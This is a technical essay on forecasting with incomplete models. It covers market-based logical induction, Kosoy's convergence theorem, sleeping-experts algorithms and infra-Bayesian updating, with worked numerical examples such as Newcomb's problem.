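Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market whose payments don't depend on a theory. They accept that logical induction is more than a market in provability, because it gives sensible prices to sentences that the theory cannot prove, but they raise three objections to it. First, it makes no use of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", so it doesn't relate the price of "there is a number with property F" to the prices of its instances as ordinary probability would. Second, it takes a theory for granted, whereas they would like to say that we trust a theory because it makes money on the market. Third, it doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

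Simple contracts are enough for claims with one quantifier. A share in "Bob will die" can pay 1 when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay 1 immediately, on condition that the owner returns it if Bob dies. With two quantifiers, this becomes harder. Consider the sentence

there is an x such that, for every y, x ≥ y.

The statement "there is a largest number" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to 100, since 100 is the largest of them. It is also true up to any other limit, so a contract that paid according to the numbers checked so far would always favour the wrong side.

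Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead let the owners of shares play a game adapted from one by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The Verifier chooses a value for each "there is", and the Falsifier chooses one for each "for every". Once no quantifiers are left, a calculation decides who wins. The owner of a share in the sentence plays as the Verifier and receives 1 if she wins, and the owner of a share in its negation plays as the Falsifier. Players may choose a finite set of numbers instead of a single one, and only one number in the set has to succeed.

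In the example, the Verifier moves first. If she chooses 10, the remaining claim is "for every y, 10 ≥ y". The Falsifier chooses 11 and wins, since 10 ≥ 11 is false. Choosing 3, 10 and 50 together doesn't help her, because he can answer with 51. Someone who buys shares in the negation at 0.4 and always adds 1 to the largest number chosen will gain 0.6 per share whenever the Verifier plays. If the quantifiers are swapped, so that the sentence is "for every y there is an x such that x ≥ y", the Falsifier moves first and the Verifier wins by repeating his number.

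The paper builds a market of polynomial-time traders who also choose moves in these games. It argues that the price of a sentence tends to 1 if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and to 0 if the Falsifier has one. Some sentences fit neither case, such as "for every program there is a time limit within which it stops, if it ever stops." This is true, but a program that could always choose a correct limit would solve the halting problem. The Falsifier has no reliable strategy either, because for any program he picks, some Verifier will choose a suitable limit. The paper establishes only that the price of such a sentence has a limit.

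The argument also has a gap for sentences that do have a winning strategy. The rules let players pass while they work out a move, and set no deadline. Suppose a sentence of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …" is true and the Verifier has chosen a correct x. The Falsifier has no winning reply, but he can pass forever, and then the Verifier never collects her 1. Her correct purchases therefore don't produce the unlimited cash that the proof requires. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also make honest players lose if they need a long time to find a good move.

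Changing the rules cannot fully repair the result if the prices are computable, as the paper intends. Suppose a program computes the market's daily price for the sentence "there is a step after which this program prints nothing", and prints a mark whenever that price is above 1/2. If the price tended to 1, the program would print forever and the sentence would be false. If the price tended to 0, the program would eventually stop printing and the sentence would be true. One side always has a computable winning strategy. If the sentence is true, the Verifier chooses the last step at which the program prints. If it is false, the Falsifier runs the program until it prints again. The price should therefore tend to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, but the program's behavior rules out both.

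This limit applies to every market with computable prices, including a logical inductor, so it weakens the case for replacing proofs with games. The complaint about quantifiers is also only partly right. In a first-order theory, each instance of a property F implies "there is a number with property F", so the limiting price of that statement is at least as high as that of any finite list of instances joined by "or". It may be higher than the limit of those prices as the list grows, which would violate the Gaifman condition. For the slow program above, every instance of "the output is 0, 1 or 2" has a limiting price of 1, but the price of the general statement stays below 1 because the theory cannot prove it. *Logical Induction* cites a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can approximate beliefs that meet this condition, are coherent even in a weak sense, and rule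 out nothing without proof. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their limiting prices don't behave like an ordinary probability in this respect either.

The objection about trusting a theory has more force. The market doesn't have to assume arithmetic, since one can start with a logical inductor for pure logic and condition it on the axioms of arithmetic. Uniform non-dogmatism guarantees a positive price for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. But theorems of pure logic are no evidence for one consistent theory over another, so the market needs other information. *Logical Induction* allows the daily list to include facts such as the pixels of a webcam image. If the list also reported the results of finished calculations, a theory that implied the right results would become more probable as they came in, which is close to the theory making money on the market.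 These results would not help the market choose between theories that agree on every calculation, such as set theory with the continuum hypothesis and set theory with its negation.

### Running time and rates of convergence

The forecaster's search through possible prices is already too slow to be practical, and keeping the traders within their budgets takes even more computation, since 40 logically unrelated sentences have about a trillion combinations of truth values to check. Admitting only traders whose running time grows linearly, for example, would speed the market up, but it would then miss patterns that slower traders would have found. *Logical Induction* presents its algorithm as a theoretical ideal, comparable to Solomonoff's, rather than as a program to run.

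The market of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh makes prices easier to find. Each trader states separately for each sentence how many shares he would buy at each price, and this number may not increase with the price. The forecaster can then find each sentence's price separately instead of searching over the prices of all the sentences at once. The traders must estimate the prices of related sentences themselves and adjust their orders.

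There is no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor will take to bring a theorem's price close to 1, and a faster algorithm would not change this. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the one the program gives on which the price is outside the margin. If φ is provable, only the first search can succeed, and it eventually does. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. The two searches would therefore decide provability, which no program can do for a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

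## Turning an incomplete model into a trader, and what the forecast then converges to

A forecaster can dominate any countable list of traders, but whether her forecasts come to agree with a true partial theory depends on who is on the list. For theory A a suitable trader was easy to find: he buys shares in a copy below 0.9 and sells them above. Kosoy constructs such a trader for every incomplete model and uses it to prove a convergence theorem. For any countable list of incomplete models, there is one forecaster such that, if the true process belongs to a model M on the list, then with probability 1

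distance from the forecast after n observations to Mₙ → 0,

where Mₙ is M conditioned on those observations. The true process can belong to several models at once, and the forecast then approaches each of them. Nobody has to tell the forecaster which models are true.

### The model after n observations

A forecast made after n observations gives probability 1 to what has already happened, so it must be compared with what the model implies given the same past. If each observation has finitely many possible values, this is the set Mₙ, formed by conditioning every measure in M on that past, as with a credal set, and adding the limits of the conditional measures. For theory A, after a first bit of 1, every measure in Mₙ gives probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1, and the first bits of later pairs remain open.

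The proof needs Mₙ to be convex, and conditioning preserves convexity. Suppose two members of M assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 to the past. To get the equal average of their conditional versions, we mix the original measures with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so that each contributes 0.08 to the probability of the past, and then condition the mixture.

If the observations are real numbers, the exact past usually has probability 0 and the ratio is undefined. Kosoy then conditions on the observations lying close to the actual ones and lets the margin shrink to zero. The theorem applies to any sets Mₙ that are convex, contain the true conditional measure with probability 1, and have a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of pasts converges and measures chosen from their sets also converge, the limiting measure belongs to the set for the limiting past. Kosoy calls such a choice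 a "regular upper bound" because these conditions make the sets large enough but don't stop them from being too large. The set of all measures would qualify, for example, but would make the theorem trivially true.

### Distance to a model, and why it needs rescaling

The distance between two sequences of observations is 1 if they differ at the first observation, 1/2 if they first differ at the second, 1/4 if at the third, and so on. The size of a function on these sequences is its largest absolute value plus the most it changes per unit of distance. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance between two measures is the largest difference between a function's expected values under the two measures, over all functions of size at most 1.

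A function of limited size can't depend much on remote observations. Suppose two forecasts are each certain of a different sequence, and the sequences first differ at the 21st observation. The forecasts are then only about one millionth apart.

This causes a problem as observations accumulate. After 20 observations, the forecast and every measure in M₂₀ agree on those 20, so the forecast can be at most about a millionth away from any of them, and after 40 the limit is about a trillionth. Even a forecaster who was always wrong about the next observation would therefore converge to every model. To fix this, Kosoy rescales the distance after each observation, so that a difference in the next observation always counts as 1, a difference in the one after it as 1/2, and so on.

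For example, suppose the forecaster has seen the first bit of a pair and assigns probability 0.5 to the second bit being a copy. The function that is 1/3 for a copy and −1/3 for a miss has size 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Its expected value is 0 under the forecast and 0.9/3 − 0.1/3 = 4/15 under every measure that obeys theory A, so the forecast is at least 4/15 (about 0.27) away from the theory.

An earlier version of the theorem, in *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, allows any rescaling, and its conclusion becomes stronger if remote observations count for more as n increases. But different scales lead to different forecasters, so before constructing the forecaster, one has to decide how far ahead its forecasts must be reliable.

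### A function that is worth more throughout the model

When the forecast lies outside the model, the trader needs a bet that is favourable under every measure in the model. Under Kosoy's rule, for example, each of three symbols has a probability of at least 0.1. The probability measures for the next symbol form a triangle, and those that obey the rule form a smaller triangle inside it. Any point outside the smaller triangle can be separated from it by a straight line. For each such line, some function has the same expected value under every measure on the line and a higher expected value under every measure on the model's side.

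If the forecast is 0.04 for the first symbol and 0.48 for each of the others, the function can be a share in the first symbol. The share costs 0.04, and its expected value is at least 0.1 under every measure in the model.

The Hahn-Banach theorem extends this picture to measures over infinite sequences, but the model must be convex. Suppose a theory claimed that copies succeed with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and nothing in between. A forecast of 0.5 is far from both, but no bet on the next copy is favourable under both, because buying at 0.5 is favourable only under the first and selling only under the second.

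Kosoy's trader also adjusts the size of his bets. He has a tolerance ε and does nothing if the distance r from the forecast to Mₙ is at most ε. Otherwise he buys a function of size at most r − ε whose average gain, under every measure in Mₙ, is at least

½ × (r − ε) × r.

With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 4/15, the function's size can be at most 1/6 and its average gain must be at least 0.022. Buying a ninth of a share in a copy at 0.5 meets both requirements, with an average gain of 0.044.

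The bet has to vary continuously with the forecast, or the forecaster may have no safe forecast to choose. Kosoy uses a selection theorem of Yannelis and Prabhakar to choose a suitable function for every forecast without jumps. The theorem applies because the average of two functions suitable for a forecast is also suitable for it, and a function suitable for one forecast remains suitable for nearby ones. The bets also shrink to nothing as the distance falls to ε, so they don't jump at ε either.

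### Waiting for bets to settle

A bet with a good average return can still ruin a trader who repeats it. Suppose the forecaster prices a copy in the 10,000th pair at 0.5 from the start. If theory A is true, a share is worth 0.9, so a trader might buy one after every observation. After 1,000 purchases he expects a profit of 400, but all his shares depend on the same bit, so with probability 0.1 the copy fails and he loses 500.

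Kosoy's trader therefore places a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals of all its bets so far differ by at most 1, and otherwise waits. The wait always ends, because each function the trader buys varies continuously with the sequence, so enough observations determine its value almost exactly. Bets on the next bit settle immediately, so they rarely cause a wait.

### Why the trader would win without limit

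Let the risk of a bet be the difference between its best and worst payoffs. Whenever the trader bets, his average gain is at least a fixed fraction α of the risk. The bounds above allow α = ε/4, which is 2.5% when ε is 0.1.

His winnings minus α times the total risk so far therefore never fall on average, whichever measure in the model is true. Mathematicians call this a submartingale. Kosoy divides time into stretches in which the trader takes on about one unit of risk each. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a process with bounded steps can fall behind its average. Here it implies that the probability of a shortfall of more than k^(3/4) after k stretches is at most

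exp(−√k / 18).

These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 a shortfall this large happens only finitely often. After the last one, the trader's winnings are at least αk − k^(3/4), apart from a constant. This bound grows without limit if the number of stretches does, because k eventually exceeds k^(3/4) by any factor.

The same estimates show that the trader's debt stays limited with probability 1. A forecaster who dominates the trader can't let him make unlimited profit with limited debt, so the total risk the trader takes on must be finite. From some point on, his unsettled bets are so small that he no longer has to wait, and he bets whenever the distance exceeds ε. His average gains on these bets also have a finite sum, so they tend to zero. Each average gain is at least ½(r − ε)r, so the distance r can't keep returning to any value above ε.

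The forecaster needs to come closer than any fixed tolerance, so the list includes a trader for each model and each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. With countably many models, this list is still countable, so one forecaster dominates every trader on it.

### Copied bits at a price of 0.5

For theory A one can use a simpler trader whose progress is easier to calculate. He starts with a capital of 1 and bets only on second bits. If a copy costs p, he chooses his bet so that a copy multiplies his capital by 0.9/p and a miss multiplies it by 0.1/(1 − p). At a price of 0.5, he bets like the trader who tested whether the second bits were fair coin tosses, spending 0.8 of his capital on shares in a copy and keeping 0.2. On the typical record of 18 copies and 2 misses, he ends with

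1.8¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 1,570.

The closer the price is to 0.9, the longer he needs for the same gain.

| Price of a copy | Multiplier for a copy | Multiplier for a miss | Typical number of pairs to reach 1,570 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 680 |
| 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 14,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | never |

The trader can never lose more than his initial capital, so a forecaster who dominates him must keep his winnings finite. Near prices of 0 and 1 he has to cap his orders, because the formula calls for an unlimited number of shares. If theory A is true and the price keeps returning to any value other than 0.9, his capital will grow without limit. So if theory A is true, the price must converge to 0.9, whatever the first bits are.

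Because he reinvests his winnings, his place on the list matters less than it otherwise would. If he is first, he can win at most 2.71, and at a price of 0.5 he typically reaches that limit after about four pairs. If he is thousandth, the limit is 2.71 million, but he reaches it after about 40 pairs. A trader who always bought 0.9 − p shares would need about 17 million pairs to reach the second limit.

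### Rules about part of an observation

Theory A makes predictions about every second observation. Kosoy's other examples concern every observation but fix only some of its features. Suppose the next number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the rule is that it is odd. If the forecaster gives these numbers probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, a share in "1 or 3" costs 0.7. When the rule is true, that share always pays 1, so the forecaster's probability of an odd number must tend to 1.

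The theorem doesn't restrict how the forecaster divides this probability between 1 and 3. Even if the number is always 3, she may keep giving 3 a probability of 0 unless another model on the list prevents it. Under the rule that each symbol has a probability of at least 0.1, she can likewise choose any forecast that respects the three minimums, however inaccurate it is.

Adding a true model can remove this freedom. Suppose the list also contains the rule that the next number is at least 2. If both rules are true, the probabilities of "odd" and "at least 2" both tend to 1. The probability of 3 is at least their sum minus 1, so it also tends to 1, even though no single model on the list fixes it.

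### Two true models and their intersection

In this example, a forecast that approaches both models also approaches their intersection, the set of measures that belong to both. The same holds for any two closed models that impose the same conditions on the future every day. Suppose the forecasts were at least some fixed distance from the intersection on infinitely many days. Because the space of measures is compact, a subsequence of these forecasts would converge to a measure outside the intersection. But their distance from each model tends to zero, so the limit would belong to both models, which is a contradiction.

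This can fail if the conditions change over time. Suppose each day is dry, rainy or snowy. In one model, it never snows. In the other, rain on day n is at most n times as probable as snow. If both models are true, snow has probability 0, so rain does too, and every day is dry.

Consider a forecaster who gives dry weather and rain a probability of 1/2 each, every day. She satisfies the first model exactly. On day 100, she would satisfy the second if she moved 0.005 of probability from dry weather to snow, and the required change keeps shrinking. Her forecasts therefore converge to both models, as the theorem requires, even though she gives rain a probability of 1/2 forever in a place where it never rains.

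The forecaster can avoid this by adding the intersection to the list as another model, since the intersection of two convex sets is convex. A countable list has only countably many finite combinations of models, so she can include the intersection for each one. The theorem then ensures that her forecasts approach the intersection of any finite number of true models.

### A process that reacts to the forecast

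The true process may depend on the forecasts themselves. The forecaster follows a fixed rule, so past observations determine her forecasts. The probabilities of a process that responds to her forecasts therefore also depend on past observations, and an incomplete model can contain such a process.

For example, suppose an adversary reads the forecast before each pair and chooses whichever first bit the forecaster considers less probable. The second bit still copies the first with probability 0.9. The forecaster never learns to predict the first bits, but this process belongs to theory A's set, so her price for a copy converges to 0.9. If the adversary could also influence the copies, the process might no longer belong to that set, in which case the theorem would not apply.

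A Bayesian would need a hypothesis that describes the adversary, and therefore also the Bayesian's own forecasts. An incomplete model can leave the adversary's behaviour open. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the research institute that supported the work, accordingly presents the method as a way for an agent to make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself. That claim is fair for the features that a listed model describes. But Kosoy's proof doesn't take computation into account, so it doesn't show that an agent with limited computing power could do this.

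### Merging of opinions

Kosoy compares the theorem with Blackwell and Dubins' result on merging opinions. Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* states the result in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event. Let P be a forecaster's prior and Q the true process. If P gives positive probability to every event that Q does (absolute continuity), the total variation distance between their conditional measures tends to zero with Q-probability 1.

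Convergence in total variation distance is stronger, because it covers every event, including events about the entire infinite future. Suppose that under theory A copies succeed with probability 0.9, and a forecaster always says 0.901. Her rescaled Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance from theory A is less than 0.002, and she will do well on any bet about the near future. But her total variation distance is 1, because she is certain that the long-run proportion of successful copies will be 0.901, and theory A gives that probability 0. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets* leaves open whether the theorem would still hold with total variation distance.

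Merging also requires much more of the prior. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. If it fails, there is a sequence of events whose probabilities tend to 0 under P but stay above some positive number under Q. Suppose P and Q merge. Then at some time T, their conditional measures differ very little after nearly every possible past. There are only finitely many pasts of length T, so P's conditional probabilities for the events tend to 0 after each of them. Q's probabilities for the events must then become very small too, which contradicts their positive lower bound.

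No single prior can meet this condition for all the processes that obey theory A. For each number c between 0 and 1, one such process has independent first bits that are 1 with probability c, so their long-run proportion of 1s is c with probability 1. The outcomes for different values of c exclude one another, so a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. For every other c, the prior gives probability 0 to an outcome that has probability 1 under the corresponding process. Kosoy's theorem covers all these processes because it only requires the forecast to approach the set.

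*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes the condition as natural on a Bayesian reading, where one forecaster believes that her opinions and another's will converge. On other readings, the paper describes it as restrictive and less natural.

Merging results also exist for sets of measures. Stewart and Nielsen report a theorem by Schervish and Seidenfeld about a closed convex set generated by finitely many measures that agree on which events have probability 0. With enough evidence, all the set's members come to agree, so the range of prices shrinks to a point. The measures in theory A's set don't meet these conditions, and they can disagree about the first bits forever. In Kosoy's theorem, by contrast, the forecast moves towards the set, but the set doesn't have to shrink.

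### Sleeping experts

Online learning, where a program makes forecasts one at a time and learns after each, has a much simpler method for theories that sometimes make no prediction. Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, call such a theory a specialist. It is awake when it makes a prediction and asleep otherwise. They had in mind tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, where each specialist might be awake only for articles that contain a particular word.

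The SBayes algorithm predicts with the weighted average of the predictions of the specialists that are awake. It then updates their weights by Bayes' rule, keeping their total weight the same, and leaves the sleeping specialists' weights unchanged. We can treat theory A as a specialist that sleeps through the first bit of each pair, and theory B as one that is always awake. Only B is awake for the first bits, so those bits don't affect the weights. Both are awake for the second bits, so Bayes' rule shifts weight between them, and after the typical record of 20 pairs the odds are 1,570 to 1 in favour of A.

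Crediting a sleeping specialist with the algorithm's own forecast gives the same result. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick" and attributes it to Chernov and Vovk. Theory A lost one bit on every pair with the fair-coin guess, but with this method, when A makes no prediction, it neither gains nor loses relative to the algorithm.

If SBayes starts with N equally weighted specialists, its regret to each one, meaning its excess total log loss over the rounds when that specialist is awake, is at most log₂ N bits. This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if no specialist is right. Here N is 2, so the regret on second bits is at most 1 bit.

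If theory A is true, this bound also implies a rate of convergence. Pricing a copy at 0.8 instead of 0.9 adds an average loss of 0.053 bits per pair, and lower prices add more. So the price is 0.8 or below on an average of at most 1/0.053, or about 19, pairs.

For losses such as the absolute error, the bounds grow with time. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) gives a regret of order √(T log N), where T is the number of rounds on which the specialist is awake. With 100 specialists and 10,000 such rounds, this is about 0.02 per round, ignoring constants. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the square root of the number of awake rounds as the natural target, and slightly improves an earlier bound that comes close to it. Betting methods can give guarantees of this kind too, since *Prediction with expert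 evaluators' advice* (2009) shows that defensive forecasting works with experts who abstain.

Sleeping experts are therefore the better tool for someone who only wants to predict the next bit of the paired stream. They are fast, and their guarantees hold after any number of rounds. Kosoy acknowledges that this part of the example is a special case of the sleeping-experts setting. The convergence theorem also applies to models that fix one feature of an observation, as the rule about odd numbers does, or set only a minimum for a probability, and it covers forecasts of later observations. For instance, if copying is exact, the forecaster's probability that the copy will succeed k pairs from now tends to 1 for every k.

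### Which models, how soon, and by what method

The theorem covers only countable lists of models, but such a list can approximate uncountably many possibilities, as with traders. For example, if copies succeed with a fixed unknown probability, the forecaster can list a model for each interval with rational endpoints, such as "between 0.70 and 0.71", and her price converges to that probability.

The lack of a convergence rate is more serious. The proof's lower bound on winnings, αk − k^(3/4), is negative until k exceeds 1/α⁴. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 2.6 million units of risk. Better estimates might reduce this number, but no deadline can hold for every process in a model. A rule may apply only after a rare event, such as an eclipse, and for any date, some process that obeys the rule has its first eclipse later. If the list also contains the opposite rule, the forecaster can't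 know by that date which to follow. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) later proved explicit finite-time bounds for a related problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions, but only for certain classes of credal sets.

The proof also gives no algorithm. According to *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, finding a safe forecast seems intractable even for a modest number of easily computed traders, whereas Bayesian inference is efficient for a modest number of easily computed hypotheses. The note suggests a way around this for traders whose bets always push the forecast downhill on some convex function g. For an incomplete model, g would measure how far the forecast is from the model. The combined bets of several such traders push the forecast downhill on the sum of their functions, and the forecast that minimises this sum is safe. Efficient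 methods exist for minimising convex functions.

The market for rain with one buyer and one seller already works this way. The buyer wanted 2 × (0.7 − p) shares and the seller offered p − 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.7, these orders push the price downhill on

(0.7 − p)² + ½(p − 0.4)²,

which is smallest at 0.6, the price at which the two orders were equal.

The note is informal, and its proposal is not yet an algorithm for Kosoy's theorem. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance has corners where its slope is undefined, so one would have to smooth it or allow several bets at the same forecast. The note also doesn't cover budgets. To keep a trader within his budget, his bet is multiplied by a factor that shrinks it. This factor depends on the forecast, so the reduced bet may no longer push the forecast downhill on any function.

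## Choosing actions when the model is incomplete

A forecaster who dominates every trader on her list has prices that respect every true model, but those prices may not be good enough to act on. Suppose an agent chooses between two options every day. The safe option always pays 0.4, and the gamble pays 1 if the next number in a sequence is 1 and nothing otherwise. The only model on the forecaster's list is the true rule that the number is odd, so she may give the number 1 a probability of 0.9 forever, even if the number is always 3. An agent who relied on her probabilities would take the gamble every day and never earn anything.

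The agent can also be wrong about actions she never tries. Suppose one restaurant gives her an average reward of 0.5 and another would give her 0.9, but the forecast for the second is 0.1. She always goes to the first, so every bet on what she would get at the second is called off. A trader who knows that the second is better never makes the profit that would correct the price. *Merging of opinions* has the same limit for Bayesians. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out, an agent's predictions converge for the policy she follows, but her beliefs about what would happen under other policies may stay wrong. (A policy is a rule that selects an action after every possible history.)

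### Two ways to use an incomplete model

Kosoy proposed in 2017 that an agent accept the market's forecast and maximise expected utility under it. One of the listed models might be the claim that anyone who follows a certain policy earns at least 0.7 a day. If this claim is true and the forecasts come to agree with it, the agent will not settle for a policy forecast to earn 0.5. But the forecasts will come to agree with it only if the agent follows the policy often enough for traders to win their bets, so the proposal still needed an account of exploration.

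The alternative is to ignore the prices of open events and choose directly from the model. For each option, the agent finds the lowest expected reward that any measure in the model allows, then takes the option with the highest such reward. Under the rule that the number is odd, the gamble has a worst case of 0 and the safe option 0.4, so she takes the safe option. If the number is always 1, she gets 0.6 a day less than the gamble would give her. She can avoid this loss only if she also considers a model that predicts the 1s.

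The argument for using the worst case is that, if the true process belongs to the model, the agent's expected reward is at least the number she calculated, however the open events turn out. Neither the best case nor an average over the set gives this guarantee.

The same essay describes a game in which this protects her. Two unrelated questions each have a probability of 1/2 of having the answer "yes". Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses which one to ask. The agent can bet on "yes" or "no", or decline to bet. She gains 1.1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. If Omega's choice did not depend on her answers, each bet would have an expected gain of 0.05. But if she would get at least one question wrong, Omega asks one that she would get wrong. If she always bets, she wins only when she would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so she loses 0.475 per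 round on average. An agent whose model includes every way in which Omega might choose will decline, because every bet has a negative worst case and declining is worth 0.

The bettor sometimes wins, so this is not strictly a Dutch book. A Bayesian who suspected the trick, or who noticed that she was wrong three times in four, would also stop betting. The worst-case agent's advantage is that she needs no hypothesis about how Omega chooses.

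### A plan that the evidence seems to overturn

An agent who makes a single choice needs no theory of updating. If she can observe something before she acts, she wants her choices to be dynamically consistent, meaning that the plan that looks best beforehand still looks best when she has to carry it out. Worst-case choice can violate dynamic consistency. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, have been developing a remedy called infra-Bayesianism since 2020.

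Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, use a fair coin to illustrate the problem. An agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". She is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probability for either. In COPY, she gets 1 if her answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, she gets 0.5 whatever she says. If it lands heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

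She has four possible plans.

| Answer if the coin lands heads | Answer if it lands tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so ordinary conditioning rules out neither. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so she no longer has a reason to prefer her original plan.

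Conditioning has dropped what she would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Under her plan, that branch contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If she keeps these amounts and continues to count the heads branch at its original weight of 1/2, then

"heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS,

"tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS.

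The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", exactly as in the table, so she keeps to her plan.

The right answer after heads therefore depends on what she would have said after tails. If she would have said "heads" after tails, the tails branch would have contributed 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, the worst case would then have been 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so she should have said "heads".

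An agent who could randomise in secret would do better than any of the four plans. If she always says "tails" after tails and says "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, she can expect 0.625 in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, partly because an environment might be able to read or influence the agent's source of randomness.

### Why a measure carries a constant

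To make this kind of update possible, each member of the set needs more than a probability measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use pairs (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability measure, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Neither number is negative. The pair values a payoff f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

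A set of such pairs, with suitable normalisation, is an infradistribution, and it values f at the lowest number that any of its pairs gives. An ordinary incomplete model is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. When the agent learns that an event L has occurred, each pair changes in two ways:

- λμ keeps only the histories in which L occurs, without rescaling them to a total of 1.
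- b increases by λ times the part of the expected payoff that came from histories in which L does not occur.

The two parts of the payoff still add up to the same total, so each pair gives every plan the same value as it did in advance, and the worst case over the pairs is unchanged. Finally, the agent subtracts one number from all the values and divides them by another, so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the coin example, she subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. This changes the value of "heads" from 0.25 to 0 and leaves "tails" at 0.5, so their order stays the same. If the set contains a single pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

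The scale factor matters when the measures disagree about how likely the evidence was. Suppose an alarm has a probability of 0.5 under one measure and 0.01 under another. The agent earns 1 if the alarm stays silent. If it sounds, she chooses between an action that earns 1 if the first measure is right and an action that earns 1 if the second is right. Ordinary conditioning gives both actions a worst case of 0. With the scale and the constant, the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under the first measure and 0 + 0.99 = 0.99 under the second. The second action is worth 0.5 under the first measure and 1 under the second. She chooses the first action because its worst case is 0.99 rather than 0.5, and a Bayesian with no strong prior would also act on the measure that made the alarm likely.

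The constant also removes the reason to avoid free information that dilation created. In White's coin puzzle, a share in heads is a good buy at 0.4 until the coin lands with "S" face up, which makes heads exactly as probable as the unknown statement S. An agent who conditions in the ordinary way then refuses to buy.

Suppose instead that she plans to buy whatever she sees, and let x be the probability of S under a given measure. The branch in which "not S" lands face up contributes 0.5 × (1 − x − 0.4) = 0.3 − x/2 to her expected gain, and she keeps this amount as the constant. Buying after "S" adds 0.5 × (x − 0.4) = x/2 − 0.2, so the total is 0.1 for every x. If she refuses after "S", she has only the constant, which falls to −0.2 when x is 1. She therefore buys, and looking at the coin does not harm her.

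The drawback is that an infra-Bayesian agent has to know her goals and her plans for the other branches before she can update, because b is an amount of utility. A Bayesian's posterior doesn't depend on what she wants. As Kosoy told Filan, an agent can also avoid updating by choosing an entire policy in advance and following it. The infra-Bayesian update leads to the same behaviour, one step at a time.

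An agent usually has several incomplete models. She can give them prior weights, as a Bayesian does with complete hypotheses, and value a policy at the weighted average of its worst-case values under the models. She then assigns probabilities to the models but not to the uncertainty within each one, which economists call Knightian.

### When someone predicts the agent

Incomplete models also suit problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box. The transparent box contains a small prize, and a predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if he expected her to take it alone. Aryal and colleagues use prizes of 1 and 10. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gets her 1 more than taking the opaque box alone. But if the predictor is reliable, agents who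 take only the opaque box get 10, while agents who take both get 1.

To model the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, Diffractor and Vanessa use one environment for each possible prediction and give the agent an infinite reward, called Nirvana, if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is then always one in which the prediction is correct. The agent takes only the opaque box, because its worst-case reward is 10, compared with 1 for taking both boxes.

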